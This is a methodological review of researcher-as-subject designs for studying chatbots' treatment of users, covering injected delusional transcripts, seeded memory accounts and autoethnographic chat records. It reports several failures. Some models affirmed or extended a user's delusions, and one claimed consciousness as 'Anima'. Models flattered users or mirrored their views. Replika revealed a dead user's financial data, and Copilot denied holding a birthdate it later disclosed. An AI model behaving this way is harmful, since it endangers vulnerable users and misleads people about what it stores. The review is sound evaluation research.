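# Researcher-as-Subject Designs in Studies of How AI Models Treat Their Users

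## What it means for the researcher to be the user

In a researcher-as-subject design, the investigator who studies how an AI model behaves toward its users also supplies the user. The investigator may be that user, play an invented one, or write a description of one for the model to read. The models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which produce text piece by piece, each piece based on the text before it. Researchers mostly use these designs to study behavior that builds up over weeks or months of conversation, because records of such conversations are private and hard to get.

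Researcher-as-subject designs only partly resemble the medical self-experimentation their name suggests. *An Unconventional Case Study of Neoadjuvant Oncolytic Virotherapy for Recurrent Breast Cancer* (Forčić, Mršić and colleagues, 2024) describes a virologist who treated her own tumor by injecting it with viruses grown in her laboratory. *Self-censorship*, an ethics article on the case, identifies her as Beata Halassy, one of the case report's authors. The results all came from her own body. Over two months the tumor shrank from 2.47 to 0.91 cubic centimeters, her antibodies to the viruses rose a hundredfold, and pathologists found far more immune cells in the tumor than before.

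In *Musical Mirrors*, Xiao (2026), a researcher and songwriter, analyzed 5,966 messages from conversations she had with ChatGPT about her own songs over many months. Measuring how much ChatGPT flattered her means examining the model's messages, so the model is the subject of measurement. But Xiao's messages are part of the stimulus, the input that the model responds to. On the fourth day she wrote, "I feel like you're just trying to flatter me," and the model's later messages depend in part on that complaint and on the hundreds of other things she typed. Any assessment of how ChatGPT treated Xiao therefore has to consider what she wrote, whereas Halassy's doctors could measure her tumor without asking her any questions.

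This also changes what a study of one person leaves uncertain. When a patient treats herself, it is unclear whether other bodies would respond as hers did. With a chatbot, the researcher can give the model the same history a thousand times and learn very precisely how it responds to that history, but still know little about how it would respond to somebody else's.

### Three things to measure

Studies of this kind often fail to distinguish the model's behavior, the user's experience and the effect on the user, though each needs its own evidence. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured all three, which makes the differences easy to see.

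The evidence for how a model behaves is the text of its answers to known inputs, scored against a stated standard and compared with a baseline. Cheng and colleagues needed no participants to collect this evidence. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts whose author other forum users had judged to be at fault. On average, the models cleared the author in 51% of cases.

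The user's experience is how the exchange felt, including whether the answers seemed good and whether the model seemed trustworthy or emotionally close. Evidence of this has to come from the user, through ratings, diaries or interviews. In the same paper, participants rated flattering answers about 9% higher in quality than non-flattering ones. They preferred the behavior that the researchers counted as a fault, so a user's satisfaction is a poor way to detect it.

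A user's experience can also change while the model stays the same. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship advice with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some participants had a chatbot that kept information about them, and others had one that started afresh each day. Participants' perceptions of the chatbot's competence and usefulness, and their feelings of closeness to it, shifted mainly with repeated exposure and much less with whether it had any personal information. If a researcher feels better understood after three months of chatting, that feeling may therefore come from repeated use, and she would have to check the model's answers to find out whether they had changed.

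The effect on the user is a change in what the person believes, intends or does. Showing this effect requires comparing them with people who had a different conversation. Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. Those who talked to the flattering model were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship afterwards. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extends this to three experiments with 2,405 people.

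A lone researcher has no such comparison group. In *When the Loop Closes*, Cheng and Song (2026) describe how one of them built an elaborate system of prompts for managing his own thinking and, within 48 hours of finishing it, began handing decisions over to the model. Two people who knew nothing about the system noticed the change, which is better evidence than self-report alone. But he has a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and Cheng and Song concede that they cannot rule out a hypomanic episode as the cause, so it remains unclear how much of the change was due to the model.

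### Four designs

The designs differ in where the user's side of the conversation comes from.

- A role-played user: the investigator invents a character and types as that character. For Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, a researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, through a 116-turn conversation with ChatGPT.
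- A hand-written profile: the investigator writes a description of a user, real or invented, and the model reads it before answering. The prompt system of Cheng and Song included a file setting out the participant's core values, self-concept and patterns of attachment.
- The researcher's own live account: the investigator uses a commercial chatbot in earnest and studies what it writes back, as Xiao did with her songs.
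- The researcher's archive replayed to models: the investigator takes records that already exist and feeds them to one or more models. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, gave a model access to ten years of one author's personal messages.

Not all of these examples fit their category well. Cheng and Song wrote their profile to build a tool, not to test how a model treats the person described. Wellyanto and colleagues tested whether a model could pass for the author in a chat with his friends and colleagues. A study of how models treat the author would use the same kind of archive but ask the models for advice or an opinion.

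A single study can combine role-play and replay. Nicholls and colleagues took the finished conversation with "Lee", a role-played user, and placed it before test questions to five different models. They sent it through an API, the channel programmers use to pass text straight to a model. People chatting at home use the app or the website, where the company may add its own instructions and memory. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares the two channels in 56 conversations of 20 turns each with two versions of ChatGPT and reports large differences. A live account and an API replay should therefore count as different designs even when the user's words are identical.

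### How information about a user reaches a model

An ordinary conversation does not retrain the model, so anything it can use about a particular person must be in the text the system gives it before each reply. The model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Nicholls and colleagues recount that the original ChatGPT had a window of 4,096 tokens, roughly 3,000 words, so after a handful of exchanges it could no longer use the beginning of a conversation. Some current windows hold more than a million tokens.

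Everything in the context window can affect the answer. Models pick up patterns in the preceding text and continue them, an ability called in-context learning. If the earlier messages are playful, mystical, or full of complaints about flattery, the next reply will tend to take account of that, and the effect generally grows as more material of the same kind accumulates. A ready-made conversation, or injected history, works the same way because it reaches the model in the same form as one the model helped write. Nicholls and colleagues could therefore give all five models the same history.

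The context window covers one conversation, so companies have added memory features to carry information between conversations. These features have changed quickly. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 account of its own system, describes three stages. From April 2024, ChatGPT kept a list of saved memories, short notes such as a travel date, written mostly when the user gave a strong cue. In April 2025, a background process began to draw on past chats without the user asking. The 2026 version continually rewrites a broader synthesis of the chats, and users can read and correct a summary of it.

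Users wrote little of this themselves, even when memory was a simple list. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 saved memories from ChatGPT users who had donated their data, and found no request from the user to remember anything in 96% of cases. About half of the entries contained psychological information, such as one user's fear of failure, particularly over big career decisions.

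A user profile is a short text about the user that the model reads before answering, whether a person or a memory feature wrote it. Akbulut and colleagues used two kinds in their experiment. For one group, a model turned answers to an intake questionnaire into a written description, so that a score of four out of five on one item became "often stays on task". For another, the researchers added a summary of all previous sessions to the chatbot's instructions each day. OpenAI illustrates the effect of memory with pairs of answers to the same question. When asked what to buy for automatic flash exposure with "my underwater photography setup", ChatGPT gave a general checklist without memory, but with memory it named a specific trigger for the user's camera housing.

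When researchers test a chatbot through their own live accounts, the test conditions depend on the account's history as much as on the question, and researchers cannot see all of that history. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the memory summary leaves things out and that the sources listed under an answer may not include every factor that shaped it. Downloading the account's data may not fill the gap, because the privacy audit *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) notes that, to its researchers' knowledge, the current ChatGPT data export no longer contains the memory entries. Deleting the history may not work either. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) cites tests from July 2025 in which chatbots sometimes deleted memories on request and sometimes brought deleted ones back.

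### Personalization and sycophancy

Personalization is any change in a model's answers caused by what it has been told or has inferred about the user. An answer that suits the user may be one the model would have given anybody, and the only way to find out is to ask the same question without the personal information. Personalization can be good, like the advice about the camera housing, or bad, like a political explanation slanted toward what the user already thinks.

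Sycophancy is the bad kind of personalization most often at issue, although a model can also flatter a user it knows nothing about. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026), which used the chat histories of 38 real users, divides sycophancy into two types that can appear in the same answer. Agreement sycophancy is excessive agreement or flattery that protects the user's self-image, such as assuring someone who behaved badly that they did the right thing. Perspective sycophancy is excessive mirroring of the user's viewpoint. For example, a model may describe a news event from a liberal or conservative perspective to match the user's, without praising the user or endorsing any claim.

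Both definitions depend on the word "excessive", so somebody has to decide where excess begins. Agreement can sometimes be checked against an outside standard, such as the verdicts of the Reddit forum, but mirroring usually cannot. Jain and colleagues accept that the line for mirroring depends on a value judgment. They asked participants how far an answer reflected their own views, which is sensible because participants know those views best. If the participant is also the investigator, however, the person making that judgment already has a stake in the result.

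Xiao described her voice to Claude as having a "prismatic quality", and Claude soon took up the phrase and affirmed it. She could not tell whether Claude had found that quality in her lyrics or had merely adopted her description. Finding out would require showing Claude the same lyrics without the phrase.

### Why researchers use themselves anyway

Huge numbers of long histories exist, but they are stored in private accounts and on company servers. Jain and colleagues point out that WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations that researchers often use, averages only 2.5 turns per user. Dash and colleagues obtained longer records through European data protection law, which lets people demand a copy of their data from a company, but they depended on those people being willing to share it.

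Researchers who study their own use of AI already have the records. The ten years of messages and Xiao's threads are two examples. *Can I Trust My Body?* (2026) is another, describing one researcher's use of ChatGPT during and between panic attacks over three years. Many such studies are autoethnographies, in which researchers systematically analyze records of their own experience. They can supply context that a stranger reading the records could not, such as what a message was meant to achieve, what was going on that day, and what they left out.

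A researcher who is also the user usually has a theory about what the records will show. Cheng and Song say that their theoretical framework came before the events they describe, and they count this in its favor because it wasn't invented afterwards to explain a distressing week. But it also means that the man who built the system, used it and interpreted the outcome had an idea of what to look for. In *Can I Trust My Body?*, the researcher acknowledges that his training affected how he prompted ChatGPT and what he kept. His prompts could contain demand characteristics, which are cues that reveal to the subject of a study what the investigator expects. A conclusion drawn from one such history may also be overfitted, meaning that it holds for that history but not for others.

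Some researchers take precautions. *The interpreter as developer* (2026), a study by a conference interpreter who built a work tool with a language model and then analyzed the process, states that one person was developer, user and researcher, and that the study lacked the usual distance that guards against self-serving description. The author checked the account against timestamped logs, kept the episodes that went badly, and limited the claims. Those steps help a reader judge whether the account is faithful to the conversations, but finding out what the model would have written to a user with no theory to test requires giving it such a user.

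## Role-played users and invented account histories

Researchers can give an invented user a history that they could not decently ask a real person to live through. They still write the user's part, so the history reflects their idea of what such a person would say. But they can know every word the model has read and can give the same words to as many models as their budget allows. The study of "Lee" by Nicholls and colleagues is the most detailed example so far.

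### Playing Lee

The researchers settled Lee's character and main themes in advance, drawing on published case reports and conversations with psychiatrists who had treated similar patients. In September 2025, a researcher opened ChatGPT in its ordinary interface, chose GPT-5.0 Instant, and typed as Lee without a script, responding to ChatGPT's replies. This kept the conversation natural, but it also meant that the researcher decided, message by message, how fast Lee got worse.

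The conversation ran to about 30,000 tokens and began with philosophical speculation. By turn 50, Lee and the model shared a theory that reality was a simulation, and the model had accepted that some of his strange perceptions fit it. By turn 116, the model had taken the name "Anima", claimed an emerging consciousness, and was helping Lee keep a log of evidence. Lee grew more dependent on it and believed he could edit reality like a system administrator. The researchers left the transcript unedited, including all of GPT-5.0 Instant's mistakes.

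Earlier tests were much shorter. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) divided the development of a delusion into four phases and gave three turns to the first, in which the user asks for help with everyday tasks. According to an article from McGill, the study tested eight models on sixteen scenarios of twelve turns each, and half the scenarios only hinted at the delusion. Nicholls and colleagues say that such tests typically last 8 to 20 turns and that a second language model usually plays the user. They doubt that a model can portray a gradual crisis convincingly over a long conversation. Their doubt is reasonable, but they did not compare their researcher's portrayal of Lee with a model's.

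### Five models with the same past

On December 16, 2025, Nicholls and colleagues sent the transcript to five models through an API. In the "zero" condition, a model received only a test message, as if from a new user. In the "partial" condition, the first 50 turns came before that message, and in the "full" condition, all 116 did. Given that history, each model continued the conversation as though it had been Anima from the start.

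The test messages, or probes, were written in Lee's voice, and each targeted a particular failure. Some invited the model to confirm a delusion. Others asked for help acting on one, such as by stopping psychiatric medication without a doctor or withdrawing from family. A few concerned the relationship itself, such as whether the model returned Lee's love. Twelve probes made sense at any point in the story, so all five models answered them at all three lengths, giving 180 responses. Another four, including a request for a letter explaining the simulation to Lee's family, depended on the whole story and brought the total to 200.

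Coders with training in psychology scored the responses on ten scales, each running from 0 (absent) to 3 (strongly present). Four scales measured risk: accepting the delusion, adding to it, advising Lee on how to act on it, and making misleading claims about AI, such as claims to be conscious. Four measured safety: challenging the delusion, showing concern for Lee, pointing him to outside help, and calming things down. The other two measured praise and warmth, and did not count toward the risk or safety totals.

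The coders did not score the five answers to the late probe that told the model it was being tested. Three people scored 40 of the other 195 responses, and their agreement was .86 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Two people scored another 20, with agreement of .89, and a single person scored each of the remaining 135. The coders did not know which model had written a response, but they knew how much history came before it, so their expectations about the effect of history could have influenced the scores.

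The averages divide the models into two groups:

| Model | Risk | Safety | Change as the history grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | Risk was already 1.65 with no history and did not change significantly |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose from 0.90 to 2.08 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose from 0.77 to 2.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose from 1.96 to 2.79 at 50 turns, then slipped to 2.47 |
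| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safety rose from 1.71 to 2.71 at 50 turns |

The gap between the groups is much too wide to come from disagreements among coders. Differences within each group were not statistically significant, so the table does not support ranking GPT-5.2 above Claude. The tests also use a small sample, the twelve shared probes, and each model answered each probe only once at each length. To see whether one answer was enough, the researchers repeated two of the 200 combinations five more times. Claude took the same position every time, while Grok gave a harmful answer four times and hedged once. The answers were reassuringly consistent for those two combinations, but the researchers did not repeat the other 198.

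The safer models, GPT-5.2 and Claude, improved because the history gave them evidence about Lee's condition. GPT-5.2 often read a single odd message from a stranger as metaphor or philosophy. After 50 turns, it treated Lee's earlier statements as signs that he was unwell and sometimes quoted them back to him. Claude typically stopped the conversation, apologized for having encouraged him, and urged him to contact somebody. GPT-4o and Gemini used the same 50 turns as background for continuing the story. Gemini often tried to protect Lee without questioning his premise, for example by telling him to keep taking his medication so that he could go on cataloging glitches in the simulation. A few of Claude's answers after the full 50 turns did something similar. A test that used only opening messages would have overestimated the safety of GPT-4o and Gemini in a long conversation and underestimated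 that of GPT-5.2 and Claude.

The riskier models mostly failed by taking Lee's view of the world for granted, which is closer to perspective sycophancy than to agreement sycophancy. All five models gave little praise, the amount did not vary with risk, and some of the most damaging answers contained none. Searching the transcripts for compliments would therefore have missed most of the harm.

The study tested models available in December 2025, including the original May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which the researchers chose because reports of real cases had implicated it. Successors have since appeared, and the study gives a hint of how much a new version can matter. GPT-5.0 Instant wrote Anima's lines in September. Three months later, GPT-5.2 Instant received those lines and had the lowest average risk score of the five models.

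### Whose history is it?

If each model had talked to Lee separately, the conversations would have diverged within a few turns. A difference in the final answers could then have come from the models or from what Lee had said to each one. Injecting the same transcript into every model removes the second possibility, which makes the technique useful for comparing models.

The drawback is that none of the five models wrote the earlier replies attributed to it. The only long chat was with GPT-5.0 Instant. Each of the five models joined that chat at a chosen point and wrote one answer to each probe. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reported that the safer models grew more cautious the longer the chats went on, which can give the impression that each model had its own long chat.

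A score at 116 turns measures what a model does after another model has encouraged Lee for 116 turns. It doesn't measure how often the model would get into that position itself. Claude might have objected at turn 20, and Lee would then have had a very different conversation or gone elsewhere. Grok might have reached by turn 30 the point that the original conversation reached at turn 116.

Nicholls and colleagues accept this drawback for the sake of a controlled comparison, and agree that letting models generate their own histories would better show how each one shapes a conversation. They also argue that inheriting a bad history is realistic, because models have to recover from their own mistakes and a user can continue an old conversation after the company has replaced the model. Another concern was that 30,000 tokens of shared history might mask any differences training had produced. They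 answer convincingly that a history that overwhelmed every model would have brought the scores closer together, whereas the scores moved further apart.

Their claim that the API gives a model no formal basis for telling injected replies from its own is weaker. It is true of the format, but Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that some models, including Claude Opus 4.5, can sometimes tell from content or style that they did not write an earlier reply, and may drift back toward what they would otherwise have said. A model that has noticed such cues might find it easier to disown Anima, although Claude apologized for Anima's messages as if they were its own.

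*LLM Spirals of Delusion* instead has each model generate its own conversation history. The language model Kimi K2 played the user, starting from 14 opening messages on topics such as conspiracies, grand discoveries and distorted time. For the tests in ChatGPT's normal interface, research assistants copied each message across by hand. This design captures how a model steers a conversation from the beginning, but Kimi K2 wrote different things to different models, so each score reflects the interaction between two models.

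The Lee study is also limited by its use of the API with no system prompt (the standing instructions that a company places before a conversation). *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as in the chat interface, while ChatGPT-5 showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction. No simple correction can therefore convert API scores to app scores, because even the direction of the error depends on the model. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) shows that the problem also affects standard benchmarks. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* also found that one API model reversed its behavior within two months. Nicholls and colleagues cite that reversal and describe their own results as a snapshot of particular models in particular configurations.

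### Length and content

Lee's conversation got more disturbed as it got longer. The 50-turn version contains some speculation and a friendly collaborator, while the 116-turn version adds Anima, the claims of consciousness and Lee's special powers. GPT-4o's risk score rises between the two versions, which could be due to either the added length or the added content.

The researchers conclude that the harm required both length and content. They concede that an equally long but ordinary conversation would be unlikely to do the same harm, and argue that content alone cannot explain the results because most models answered the same probes without catastrophic failure when there was no history.

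The conclusion does not follow, because the zero condition removes both the length of the history and its content, and so cannot show which mattered. A history of five intensely delusional turns might have done as much damage as one of 116. One informal check suggests that this could be true for Grok. With no history, Grok told Lee plainly that it had no feelings and could not return his love. When the researchers added the name Anima and some shared discoveries to the same message, Grok declared its love for him.

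In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the content of a model's earlier replies from the effect of their length. They took finished conversations in which a user had revealed a task bit by bit, kept the user's messages, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Because this also shortened the history, they made another version of 264 conversations in which they repeated the word until each replacement was as long as the original reply. The average score improved by .069 with the short replacements and by .068 with the long ones. The content of the earlier replies had therefore lowered the scores, and their length had made almost no difference.

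Those tasks involved things like mathematics, code and summaries, so the result cannot be applied to delusions, though the same method could be used to study them. Replacing Anima's replies with neutral text of the same length, while keeping Lee's messages, would show how much of GPT-4o's behavior depended on what Anima had said.

Researchers can also edit the user's side of a conversation. *DailySafe* (2026) took 60 conversations about everyday risks and changed one earlier user message so that the danger either remained or disappeared. In one case, a garage had 2.10 meters of clearance and the user's vehicle was either 2.26 or 2.00 meters tall. GPT-6 Sol went along with the plan in 17% of trials when the danger remained and in 85% when it was gone. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 3% and 73%. The two versions of each history are nearly identical in length, so the difference has to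 come from what the user said.

Researchers have less freedom to rewrite real histories. *DelusionEval* (2026) injects conversations from 18 people who, according to a summary from Stanford (2026), reported psychological harm from chatbots. It varies how many earlier messages a model sees, then uses a statistical model to separate the effect of that number from that of how often the chatbot had already behaved badly. Using real conversations avoids the question of whether Lee is believable, but statistical adjustment is weaker than an edit that changes only one thing.

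Replaying fixed messages is also limited because, as Li and colleagues state, it leaves out how the user would have adapted. If Anima had answered every message with "Acknowledged", Lee would hardly have kept confiding in it for 116 turns.

### Accounts for people who do not exist

An injected transcript is of little use for studying the memory features described earlier, because those features are part of the commercial products. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) say in *FORGETMENOT* that they worked through the chatbots' websites because the companies' APIs do not include long-term memory. Researchers who want to study memory have to open an account, tell the chatbot about the account's supposed owner, and come back later. This is called seeding the account.

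Jarin had already tried a small version. *Dead Men Tell No Tales* (van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou, 2025) examined how chatbots handle the data of users who have died. The researchers opened six accounts, three with ChatGPT and three with Replika, a companion chatbot. On each, they told the chatbot a fake name, age, country, hobbies and credit card number, waited a day, and then asked six questions. For some questions, they posed as the account holder and asked what would happen to the chats after death or whether their children could take over the account. For others, they posed as a friend of the dead owner and asked for the owner's age and card number, or asked the chatbot to pretend to be the owner.

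ChatGPT refused to reveal the data or impersonate the owner, though it indicated that a friend with access to the account could have the history deleted without proving that anyone had died. Replika gave out personal and financial information and agreed to play the dead person. Using invented data makes the test safe to run, and a fake card number is a good marker because a chatbot is very unlikely to produce the same digits by chance. But a test with a handful of accounts and a one-day wait can show only that such an answer is possible. Van Kempen and colleagues call the findings preliminary.

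In *FORGETMENOT*, the larger successor, Jarin and colleagues seeded accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika with details about two invented people in June and July 2026. Each person had about 83 personal details, from diet to medical history. The researchers chose plausible but rare details so that a correct answer would point to the account's memory rather than a lucky guess. A language model drafted the conversations, with typos and abbreviations, and software typed them into the websites. In the basic version, the user never asked the chatbot to remember anything.

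The researchers then deleted the chat history, left the memory feature on, and asked about each detail. ChatGPT had stored 81% of the details and Claude 31%. On average across the five chatbots, 21% of the seeded details were missing from the memory page shown to the user but came out under direct questioning. The wording of the question also mattered. Copilot denied having a user's date of birth when asked directly, then disclosed it in response to a different kind of prompt.

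Jarin and colleagues deleted both chats and memories, waited 48 hours, and asked again. ChatGPT still answered 27% of the direct questions correctly in the basic version, including specifics such as a diagnosis of ulcerative colitis. Copilot answered 24% correctly, Claude 0.6% and Gemini none. A researcher who clears an account between two conditions of an experiment therefore cannot assume that the second condition starts without information from the first, so a fresh account is safer.

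Even when the user is invented, traces of the researcher can get into the study. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* used new email addresses and ChatGPT's temporary chats, which kept one conversation from affecting the next. Jarin and colleagues made sure the details used to register an account did not overlap with the invented person's.

Seeded accounts are tidier than real ones. The two invented people in *FORGETMENOT* each disclosed all their details in about 13 sessions, without contradicting themselves or changing their minds, whereas a real user might mention a divorce in March and a new partner in August. Two people are also a very small sample, as Jarin and colleagues acknowledge. Their probes test what a chatbot can recall about someone, but testing for personalization requires questions that do not mention the stored details.

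In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) ran 3,000 trials asking six models about the 2026 US midterm elections, with the questions and search results fixed and only a short invented memory about the user varied. When the memory stated a preference for a particular publisher, that publisher was 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources cited. Memories that described the user as a Republican, or as distrustful of mainstream media, shifted citations politically to the right. Memories describing distrust of the media also increased citations of sources carrying misinformation or conspiracy theories by 6.3 points, though the effect differed greatly between models. Because only the memory varied, it must have caused these shifts.

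Hagar could be this precise because he ran the models in an open-source harness instead of a commercial chatbot. A harness is the software that assembles what a model reads and connects it to tools such as web search. This one records every piece of text sent to the model, and Hagar turned off the feature that usually loads files from the computer it runs on, so that a researcher's own settings could not affect the experiment. He measured how models respond to a memory that they certainly received. Only an account on ChatGPT can show whether ChatGPT would have written that memory, or retrieved it for a question about the midterms.

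### Letting AI agents run the accounts

Typing as an invented person is slow. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to do it instead. The paper studies the personalized feed of posts on the social network X, but the design could be adapted to chatbots.

The researchers wrote 14 personas based on US census data and a survey of political attitudes, and opened 80 accounts for each, 1,120 in all. For 24 days in November 2024, GPT-4o read the posts that X showed each account and decided, in character, whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. GPT-4o received the same instructions for every account with the same persona. A quarter of each persona's accounts showed X the persona's own details. Another quarter changed the age, another the gender suggested by the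 name, and the last the location.

This separates two things that always go together in a real person. A 60-year-old and a 25-year-old see different posts partly because X knows or guesses their ages and partly because they click on different things. Morosini and colleagues define the effect they want as

Δ = E[*Y* | *s*₁, *π*] − E[*Y* | *s*₀, *π*]

Here *Y* is a property of the feed, such as the share of political posts, and E stands for its average. The symbols *s*₁ and *s*₀ are two versions of what the platform can see, such as two ages, and *π* is the user's behavior. Because *π* is the same in both terms, any difference comes from the platform's response to age.

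Averaged over all personas, changing these details had almost no effect. Within single personas, significant effects appeared about twice as often as chance would predict, and they went in both directions, so the same change could bring more of some kind of post to one persona and less to another. A study with one persona could have reported either result as the general rule. Because chance could account for about half of the significant effects, many of them are probably flukes, and the evidence that personas differ is stronger than the evidence for any individual effect.

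Morosini and colleagues argue that any oddities in how GPT-4o plays a persona cancel out because they are present on both sides of the comparison. This supports the claim that age caused the difference, but the difference may not match what real people would see, since X was responding to GPT-4o's version of a conservative retiree or a young progressive.

If this design were moved to a chatbot, how well the agents play their personas would matter more. An agent on X only has to choose among four actions, but an agent talking to a chatbot has to write messages that become the interaction history whose effect is under study. The personas on X also followed the same instructions throughout, regardless of what they read. This makes the comparison clean, but it means the design cannot represent a user like Lee, whose beliefs changed because of what the model told him.

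## Researchers' own long-term chats and personal archives

Researchers who study their own conversations with a model do not have to guess how the user would react to the model. Their records cover months or years in which their plans, moods and opinions change. The researchers know which of their messages were true, which were jokes, and which were attempts to get a better answer. The records also include things that few people would give to a stranger, such as unfinished songs, dating-app messages and late-night talks with a close friend.

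Most of these researchers practice autoethnography, and several combine it with autobiographical design, in which people build a system for their own long-term use and study what happens. An autobiographical designer has usually chosen the model, written its instructions and decided what it may read, so both the tool and the user being studied are unusual.

### Nine months of conversation

Xiao's messages to and from ChatGPT come from three long threads that ran from July 25, 2025 to May 5, 2026. In them, she discussed 16 of her own pieces, including songs in English and French and three piano solos. She wrote the words and music herself and wanted ChatGPT only to describe what it found in them. One evening, she sent more than thirty revisions of a six-line draft of a song called "Gaze" over four hours. When she changed "an endless maze" to "your endless maze", GPT-5 replied that the song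 had turned from an abstract meditation into a direct address. Unlike an outside rater, she could compare that reply with the effect she wanted.

She calls the work of keeping ChatGPT in this role "calibration". She told it to act as a mirror, told it to stop when it offered its own lyrics, and asked it to justify its praise. When it opened with warnings, she asked it to save them for the end. The instructions did not last, so she had to repeat them in each new thread and often with each new model version.

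Xiao searched the threads for episodes of interpretation and adjustment. She used language models to suggest recurring patterns and examples, which she checked by hand. She gives no counts, so readers learn that ChatGPT flattered her and that she objected, but not whether it flattered her less by the following spring.

Her most interesting finding is that the replies about a song based on the Latin Requiem, which she discussed in all three threads, became less mystical over time. In the first thread, GPT-4o called the cycle of songs around it "devastatingly beautiful" and compared it to a transfiguration. In the second, GPT-5.2 discussed how Fauré, Britten and Pärt had cut the same Latin text. Some accounts of long chatbot use describe the opposite drift. Xiao admits that she cannot tell how much of the change came from her own habits and how much from model updates. The song may have changed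 too. She dates the printed lyrics to December 14, a month after the first thread ended, so GPT-4o probably read an earlier draft.

She nevertheless concludes that the direction of drift depends on calibration, and that whether a model helps "depends on what the user does, not on what the model is." Her record can't support that, because a newer model with a plainer style would explain the change just as well. She also showed finished songs to Claude and Gemini, which had no history with her, and Gemini wrote that the speaker in her songs might carry karmic guilt for betraying someone in a past life. She attributes this to the lack of calibration, but Gemini is also a different model. Giving the same songs to ChatGPT in a fresh account would have helped separate the two explanations.

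The quoted replies are good evidence of what ChatGPT wrote to Xiao, and her account of feeling closer to her own material is evidence about her experience. She did not try to show that the songs got better.

### Knowing what the messages meant

Old messages contain many things that only their writer understands. For example, Wellyanto uses the Indonesian slang "ok2", and the model meant to imitate him treated it as a typo until he listed it in a description of his writing style.

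His archive holds 434,085 messages from 2013 to 2024, taken from six platforms including Facebook Messenger, iMessage and Tinder. He sent only 38.9% of them, and the conversations include 2,949 other people, none of whom had agreed to take part. He added the results of a 120-question personality test, the description of his style, and a 2,400-word autobiography he wrote in an hour. Before each reply, software searched the archive for the 50 passages closest in meaning to the current chat and gave them, with the other material, to Gemini 1.5 Pro.

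Twenty of his friends then judged the imitation. Each judge chatted for up to ten minutes with two players about a problem, such as getting a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and then chose the player they thought was Wellyanto. In ten rounds, the model played against another friend who was also imitating him, and the judges picked the model seven times. In twenty rounds, the model played against Wellyanto himself, and the judges picked Wellyanto 13 times. Judges guessing at random would produce a split at least as uneven as 7 to 3 about a third of the time, and one at least as uneven as 13 to 7 about a quarter of the time, so Wellyanto and colleagues do not claim that the model beats his friends or that it loses to him.

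The results also cannot show what the archive contributed, because the researchers did not test a version of the system with instructions but no personal data. They concede that the instructions alone might account for much of what they saw. Their best evidence that the archive mattered is informal. An early prototype that drew only on WhatsApp, where Wellyanto talked to his family, was polite and reserved, while one that drew only on Tinder was aggressively flirtatious. Anyone who gives a model their personal history is therefore also choosing which side of themselves to include.

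The judges were other people who did not know beforehand that a computer was playing, which makes this study stronger than most self-studies. When the researchers asked at the end whether any player might have been an AI, 6 of the 20 judges said they had suspected it. But Wellyanto had helped design the test, recruited the judges from among his friends, and answered two chats at once as himself. Nobody can repeat the experiment, because the team destroyed the processed messages to protect privacy and Google has retired the model. The study measures how well a model can imitate one person, but it offers little evidence about that person's experience and none about how the model would treat him as a user.

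### Speaking for the record

People may stop speaking freely in private if they know that a model will learn from what they say. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happened to its lead author, who has a speech impairment and has communicated by typing for more than a decade. For seven months, he typed his side of face-to-face conversations into an app that saved everything, and collected 19,764 messages.

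Within two weeks, he noticed that he was avoiding swear words, gossip and dark jokes. When he wanted to complain to a friend about a neighbor, he went back to his old notes app so that there would be no record. Only he could report what he had held back, because an outsider could not have learned it from reading all 19,764 messages. This is perhaps the clearest advantage of having the researcher as the user.

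The team then removed more of his rougher messages by filtering out 269 with offensive language, partly because Weinberg did not trust a model to know when swearing was appropriate. They used the rest to fine-tune GPT-4.1-mini, that is, to train an existing model further on a small set of examples. They cut each message off after each word in turn and trained the model to supply the remainder. Because fine-tuning changes the model, the model could write like him without any conversation history. The app gave it only the message he was typing and a short instruction with his name. Weinberg had compared how this model and the alternatives completed openings such as "my research is" and chosen the one that sounded most like him.

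From June to August 2025, the app offered to continue his sentence after nearly every word. He accepted a suggestion in 153 of 6,564 messages, or 2.3%. In 114 of the 153, he accepted every suggested word, which Weinberg and colleagues interpret as strong agreement between the model and his intentions. That interpretation overstates the agreement, because the calculation leaves out the messages in which he accepted nothing. While helping a friend fix code, he rejected 738 suggestions and accepted two. In two hours at an airport, he rejected all 130. He typed about 42 words per minute in messages where he accepted suggestions, compared with 31 in the others. But he chose when to accept them, and those messages may have been easier to write anyway. The researchers call the gain marginal and base none of their conclusions on it.

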